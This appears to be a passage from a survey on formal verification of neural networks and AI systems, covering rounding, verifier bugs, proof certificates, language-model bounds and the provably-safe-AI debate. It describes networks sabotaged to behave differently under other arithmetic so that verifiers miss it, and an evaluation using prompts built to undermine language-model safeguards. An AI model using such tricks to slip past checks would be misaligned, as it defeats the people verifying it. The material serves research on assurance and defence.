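A proof about a controller covers every state in a region, including states that nobody has simulated. For example, the properties in the competition's benchmark of safety certificates for control tasks cover the entire bounded state space. Certified accuracy, by contrast, counts separate proofs, each about one small box around one test image.

Together these boxes cover almost none of the input space. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 2/255, the box spans at most 4/255 of the range in each of 3,072 dimensions, so it fills at most about 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³ of the space. That fraction overstates the problem because nearly all of the space is meaningless noise, but a new photograph will still almost certainly be outside every box.

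Certified accuracy is therefore a statistical estimate for new images. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in the competition's certified-training benchmark has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images. If those images are a random sample, the network's certified accuracy on new images from the same source is probably between 65.1% and 67.0%. The estimate does not show which new images are robust, it does not apply if the source changes, and it is too high if the designers tuned their settings on the test images.

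One could run the verifier on each new image as it arrives, but the correct class would be unknown. A passed check would therefore prove only that all nearby images receive the same label as the new image, and that label could still be wrong.

### Rounding and the network on the device

Verifiers usually prove statements about real numbers, while devices calculate with rounded ones. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of inputs it processes at once.

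In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built digit classifiers that behave normally under one numerical precision or order of addition and misbehave under another. Accuracy was 98.11% in some settings and 0.11% in others. For one network on a graphics processor, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to change accuracy from one figure to the other.

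They then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including several versions of β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. All ten failed to detect the bad behaviour in at least two of the networks. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the device still rounds. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the device's output if the device always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier copies that order, precision and rounding exactly. If the order can vary, they know of no verifier that gives this guarantee.

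Rounding is a much smaller problem for an honest designer than it is in these sabotaged networks. At w = 1.2, the running example stays 0.3 below its limit, a gap millions of times the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Requiring a safety margin is a sensible precaution for designers who trained the network themselves, but it gives little protection to someone who receives a network from a stranger. Even without sabotage, rounding can matter near a decision boundary. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shanmugavelu and others in which changing only the order of operations caused misclassifications.

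Quantisation makes a larger change. It stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, which produces a different network. Suppose the running example passes at w = 1.45, but the device can store only multiples of 0.4. Quantisation then rounds the weight to 1.6, which violates the property at x = 1, so the designer has to verify the quantised weights. A designer can also make the opposite mistake of verifying a quantised network when the real system uses the original weights. Teuber and colleagues object that one earlier analysis of collision avoidance required quantisation and so covered only a substitute for the real system.

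Quantisation could make exact claims about the device easier, though. Szász and colleagues point out that fixed-point arithmetic, which many quantised networks use, has a bounded rounding error that a verifier can account for.

### Counterexamples without tolerance

Rounding also caused trouble in the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the specification to within a fixed tolerance. This effectively changed the problem being checked, so one tool could prove the property while another returned an accepted counterexample, and both could count as correct.

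In the running example, the property holds exactly at w = 1.5. The input x = 1.00005 gives an output of 1.500075, which is above the limit, but this input lies outside the region. A check with a tolerance of 0.0001 would have accepted it as a counterexample to a true property.

For 2026, the organisers tightened the rule. They run the network on the submitted input in a fixed reference environment and distinguish three cases:

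- If the input is in the region and the output violates the property, both without tolerance, the counterexample is correct. It also proves that any tool that answered "holds" was wrong.
- If the input is in the region but the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool receives full points. The organisers do not use the result against tools that answered "holds".
- Otherwise, the counterexample is invalid.

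The middle category allows for tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference calculation is also rounded, so extremely close cases can still depend on numerical details. The rule makes the verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the software.

### Bugs in verifiers

A false "holds" is much more dangerous than a false "violated", because it comes with no evidence anyone can check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers often have more than 20,000 lines of code and that there have been several reports of soundness bugs.

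Such bugs can go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answer to a hard question when every tool fails to find a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team therefore contributed a benchmark called SoundnessBench to the 2026 competition. Some of its 60 questions have counterexamples deliberately made hard for attacks to find, so a tool that answers "holds" to one of these questions is wrong. The competition's logic puzzles also have known answers. ACT includes a simpler test that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within the bounds ACT has computed. An output outside those bounds would reveal a bug.

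Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results for Agate in the main track, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include "violated" answers without a valid counterexample, so not every incorrect result is a false proof. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug that made the tool's counterexamples invalid. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result, which is a good reason not to rely on a single verifier for anything important.

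### Certificates that another program can check

Proving a large verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can output a proof for a much simpler program, the proof checker, to check. Then only the checker has to be trustworthy.

For a ReLU network, the proof is a tree. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf contains a reason why its linear constraints have no solution. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, sets out the usual form of this reason, a Farkas certificate. If the constraints are A·v ≤ b, the certificate is a list y of multipliers that are zero or positive and satisfy

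yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0

Multiplying each constraint by its number and adding them all up then gives "0 ≤ a negative number", which is impossible.

In the running example at w = 1.2, the tree needs one split. When x is positive, a counterexample would have to satisfy x ≤ 1 and −1.2x ≤ −1.5. Multiplying the first inequality by 1.2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.3, which is false. When x is negative, the constraints are −x ≤ 1 and 1.2x ≤ −1.5, and the same multipliers give the same contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input, that the constraints come from the network, and that the arithmetic is correct. It can do this with exact fractions, so the proof does not depend on any rounding in the verifier.

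*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this approach for network verifiers. If a numerical error makes the verifier wrongly report that a property holds, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning. Marabou can produce such proofs, but its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out, so it could make rounding errors of its own. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the checker's core correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). The extra reliability makes large proofs harder to check.

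More recent work covers other verifiers. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* defines a proof format, based on activation patterns, that several tools can share, and proves its checking algorithm correct. *TorchLean* (2026) treats outside solvers as untrusted and checks their bounds and certificates in the theorem prover Lean, but it does not yet reproduce the full search of α,β-CROWN. Some verifiers simplify a network before analysing it. For these, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) adds a proof that the simplified network is a valid stand-in for the original.

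Proof size is the main practical obstacle. A counterexample is a single input, but there may be no short proof that none exists. A method that always produced a short proof would show that NP = coNP, which most researchers think is unlikely. In practice, the proof grows with the search. The final check of the eight-dimensional quadrotor controller from CT-BaB examined 2.7 billion boxes, so a similar proof tree would have more than a billion leaves. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports removing between 37% and 82% of a proof, but what remains still grows with the search. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs for "holds" as a longer-term goal.

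A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, but it usually covers the network only in exact arithmetic. It does not show that rounding on the device is harmless or that the model of the drone is right. Engineers can at least make these assumptions explicit by proving the whole system safe in a theorem prover. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how the tool Vehicle exports a verified network property for use in such proofs. In the theorem prover Imandra, the property becomes an axiom about a function whose definition is hidden, so if the verifier was wrong, the system-level proof starts from a false assumption. The developers hope to import the verifier's proofs as well, so that Imandra can check the property instead of assuming it.

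## How far the guarantees reach: scale, specifications and the dispute over AI safety

Verifiers have proved safety properties mostly for small controllers and for tiny regions around images. Three things limit their use on larger systems: the number of unstable units, the size of the region that a proof must cover, and the difficulty of writing the desired property as a formula over inputs and outputs. More computing power helps with the first two but not the third.

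### Unstable units and attention

A complete verifier's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear units (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). The number of parameters matters much less, as the proofs about VGG-16 showed.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add a nonlinearity that is harder to bound than a ReLU. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its attention layers, each token gives every token j a score s_j, and a function called softmax turns the K scores into weights that add up to 1:

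a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

Every weight depends on every score. Softmax also has no linear pieces, so splitting cannot reduce it to a finite number of linear cases.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of this problem exactly. Given an interval for each score, their method finds the lowest possible value of the weighted average Σ c_j·a_j, where the c_j are fixed numbers. If the other scores stay fixed, raising one score always moves the average in the same direction, so the minimum occurs with every score at an end of its interval. There are 2ᴷ such combinations for K tokens, but only K + 1 need checking. With the tokens sorted by increasing c_j, these are the combinations that give the first k tokens their highest scores and the rest their lowest, for k from 0 to K. For example, if c = (0, 1, 2) and every e^(s_j) lies between 1 and 3, the four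 candidates are 1, 0.6, 0.71 and 1, so the minimum is 0.6.

No method that uses only the separate intervals can give a tighter bound, but the results are still modest. On artificial attention problems, the method certified 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tested small digit classifiers that divide each image into 16 patches, with a radius of 0.03. For telling 0 from 1, the method certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, up from 20.3% with CROWN. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Further progress would require accounting for how scores change together, which separate intervals don't capture.

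### Regions that are too large

Splitting the input region has worked for controllers with up to about eight dimensions, as in CT-BaB. Robustness proofs work in thousands of dimensions only because each region is tiny. A useful property of a language model would often have to hold for all prompts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

An input of unlimited length is not always an obstacle, though. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* studies networks that read one token at a time and update each entry h of an internal state by

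h_new = a·h + u

where a lies between 0 and 1. If a = 0.5 and u can be anything in [−1, 1], a state that starts in [−2, 2] stays there however long the text is. Applying this idea layer by layer can certify the verdict on a film review for every number of repetitions of a given passage before it, even if an attacker replaces words with synonyms.

Training for this certificate shows another way a surrogate loss can fail to capture the property. In some of these networks, the update is roughly h_new = a·h + (1 − a)·x. If x lies in [−1, 1] and h starts at 0, the interval for h after 512 tokens has radius 1 − a⁵¹². With a = 0.9999, this radius is only 0.05, but it approaches 1 as the text grows. Training on bounds for 512-token reviews can therefore lower the loss by making the state change more slowly, without improving the bound for longer texts.

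The remedy is to compute the loss from a bound that holds for every number of repetitions. With this loss and a limit on how long the state can retain information, a model with two layers of width 64 classified 83.7% of reviews correctly and had certificates for 72.2%. But it retained no detectable trace of a review after another 4,096 neutral words, and the method certified no reviews when the preceding text could be any sequence of eight chosen tokens.

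### Properties without a formula

Whether a property fits the form "f(x) lies in Y" depends partly on how far into the future it extends. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not choose "forward" when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead. This rule is a formula over the network's inputs and outputs, so an ordinary verifier can check it. "The robot never collides" also depends on what happens after each action, so the verifier needs a model of the surroundings. Even a proof with a Lyapunov or barrier function requires such a model.

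Even a property of a single language model response can lack a complete formal specification. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) states that harmfulness has none, and substitutes a program that passes or fails each response, such as a toxicity classifier or a set of rules for insecure code. Any guarantee then applies to the program's verdicts, so it can hold even when the program misjudges a response.

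### Bounds built into large networks

The largest image classifiers with certificates use Lipschitz bounds to avoid the search over unstable units. A function has a Lipschitz bound of K if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K·d. The running example has a bound of w. If f has a bound of K and its sign decides between two classes, the decision cannot change within a distance |f(x)|/K of x.

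Multiplying the bounds of the layers in a chain gives a bound for the whole chain. With 32 layers that each have a bound of 2, the product is about 4 billion, but if each layer has a bound of 1, the product stays at 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) achieves this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Its largest network, with two billion parameters, classified 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 22.4%.

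These radii are ordinary Euclidean distances. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness steps in one colour value, but less than a tenth of a step if every value of a 224-by-224 image changes equally. The extra size also improved the result little at this radius, since an earlier network with 86 million parameters had reached 40.7% using generated training images.

LipNeXt contains no attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues modified attention to make a bound possible and trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025). With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is sound but too large to be useful.

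The true sensitivity is probably far lower, because the bound multiplies the worst cases of every layer, and these rarely occur together. On one batch of text, the largest activation in that transformer was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

*BlockCert* (2025) makes a weaker claim about TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters. It replaces blocks of the model with simpler copies and uses a theorem proved in Lean to combine the blocks' errors into a bound for the whole model. But it measures the individual errors on recorded prompts and explicitly claims no guarantee for all inputs.

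### Language models on one prompt at a time

Wadhwa and colleagues obtained sound bounds for much larger language models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by fixing the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one prompt can lead to many responses. Their method, BEAVER, builds a tree of these responses. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to extend it. When a response is complete, the checking program passes or fails it.

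Suppose the passing responses found so far have a total probability of 0.5 and the failing ones 0.2. The probability that the model gives a passing response is then between 0.5 and 0.8. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and they narrow as it continues.

The method works at 70 billion parameters because the prompt is a single point, so the verifier only runs the model as usual and never has to bound a nonlinearity over a region. The search covers the model's possible outputs instead of its possible inputs.

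The next table gives the toxicity results for 300 prompts. Each prompt combined the beginning of a text likely to provoke toxic language with instructions meant to undermine the model's safeguards. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a passing response is below 90%, and as safe otherwise.

| Model | Average bounds on passing | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
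| Qwen3, 4 billion | 68–91% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 3–32% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0–39% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 57–79% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2–24% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. A baseline that sampled complete responses proved only 34 prompts risky for the Llama model. The prompts were deliberately hostile, so the table does not show how often these models write toxic text in ordinary use.

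A proof about one prompt does not apply to a slightly different one, so Wadhwa's team also sampled prompts at random from a defined collection to estimate how many were risky. In a test on leaked email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection was risky for each of the five models. Responses were at most 16 tokens long in that test and 32 in the others. The tree grows rapidly with response length, which is the main obstacle to extending the method.

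### The case for provably safe systems

No one has proved a broad safety property of a large language model, but some researchers think that formal proof should be the basis of AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call it the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that fine-tuning a model to follow human preferences is not enough when an AI, or a person misusing one, looks for weaknesses, and that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

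Their plan relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a checker for the formal language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and run it only if the checker accepts the proof. Secure hardware would block any program without such a proof. In their example of a terrorist who wants to release a virus, the design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only if given a proof of safety.

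Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover algorithms and AI to translate these into ordinary code for deployment, because they consider the networks' inner workings too messy to verify easily. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers and automatically extracted a Python program from it. They then proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly, though the proof does not cover the network itself.

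### Physical models and competitive software

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing library for Python, wants formal verification to be part of AI safety but thinks many papers overclaim. One objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. This is fair for any property that covers a broad range of prompts. Another objection is that proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to a model that uses floating-point numbers. This is too strong, because a property that holds with a comfortable margin can survive small rounding errors.

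Neither point counts much against Tegmark and Omohundro, who would replace the network before verifying anything. A more serious objection to their approach is that a proof about the physical world needs a model of that world, and someone has to show that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

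Other critics add that accurate laws would not be enough. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person would also require knowing the detailed initial state of that person's body, which nobody can measure. A buyer would also have to confirm that the actual machine matches the design in the proof.

Omohundro has replied that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they need not verify arbitrary ones. He also argues that physics already has complete laws for everyday conditions and that engineers have good models based on them. His immediate aim is to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI.

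The point about design is persuasive when the property is narrow. A designer can prove that a synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens without simulating a human body, because the rule covers only the machine's inputs and outputs. The point about physics is weaker, because engineers who know the laws still need the initial conditions and must bound the error of every approximation they make. They are therefore still far from being able to prove that a sequence is harmless to people.

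Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can replace machine learning at the tasks it does best. If it cannot, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and the networks' risks will remain. Restricting AI to being a tool does not solve the problem either, because a user can put the tool in a loop that carries out whatever it recommends.

### Can alignment be certified in principle?

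Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable. Tractable means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Complete here means that the procedure certifies every aligned system. The argument makes these assumptions:

- The systems include expressive ReLU networks and, for the strongest result, transformers that can carry out any computation.
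- Alignment has an exact mathematical definition.
- For any finite set of inputs, two systems exist that behave identically on all of them, although only one is aligned.

The first theorem combines the NP-completeness of ReLU verification with Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with a fixed context length and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem. For these models, the first theorem shows only that verification is hard in the worst case.

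The second theorem concerns evidence. Take a system that reads a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and call it aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. A verifier that tests no input in that range gets the same results from both, so a sound verifier has to reject both, even though the first is aligned. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide where this could happen.

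This proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by running it on chosen inputs, but the verifiers used for trained networks read the weights. In Agarwal's example, such a verifier would compare θ with 0.05. In the running example, comparing w with 1.5 settles the property for infinitely many inputs. The second theorem therefore limits testing but does not apply to methods that analyse the weights.

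Agarwal's experiment does not close this gap. The experiment used a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds could certify this property on a smaller square with 49% of the area, but not on one with 64%. A complete verifier could split the square and would probably decide the property quickly for such a small network.

The worst-case hardness in the first theorem applies to bounded regions, but it rules out only a fast method that works for every network. A designer needs just one network that does its job and passes the check, and can use certified training to look for it. It does not matter if the verifier fails to certify many other safe networks. Agarwal agrees that sound verification over bounded regions remains possible. Some properties are easy to prove over unbounded regions too. For example, min(w|x|, 1.5)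 never exceeds 1.5 for any real x. For advanced AI, the more immediate problem is the assumption that alignment has an exact definition, because nobody has such a definition.

### AI theorem provers and trained networks

AI theorem provers have become much better since Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, and *TorchLean* provides a formal description of neural networks in Lean that such provers could use. However, a search of preprints in late 2026 found no case in which an AI theorem prover had proved something about a trained network. The search was brief and did not cover news or company announcements, so it may have missed examples. AI has at least helped to build Vibecheck, one of the leading verifiers.

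AI provers may also be poorly suited to proofs about trained networks. A hard mathematical theorem can have a fairly short proof that depends on a good idea, but a proof about a network may consist of millions of cases with no common pattern, and conventional verifiers already handle those cases efficiently. AI might help more by proposing a barrier function or a network design that needs fewer cases.
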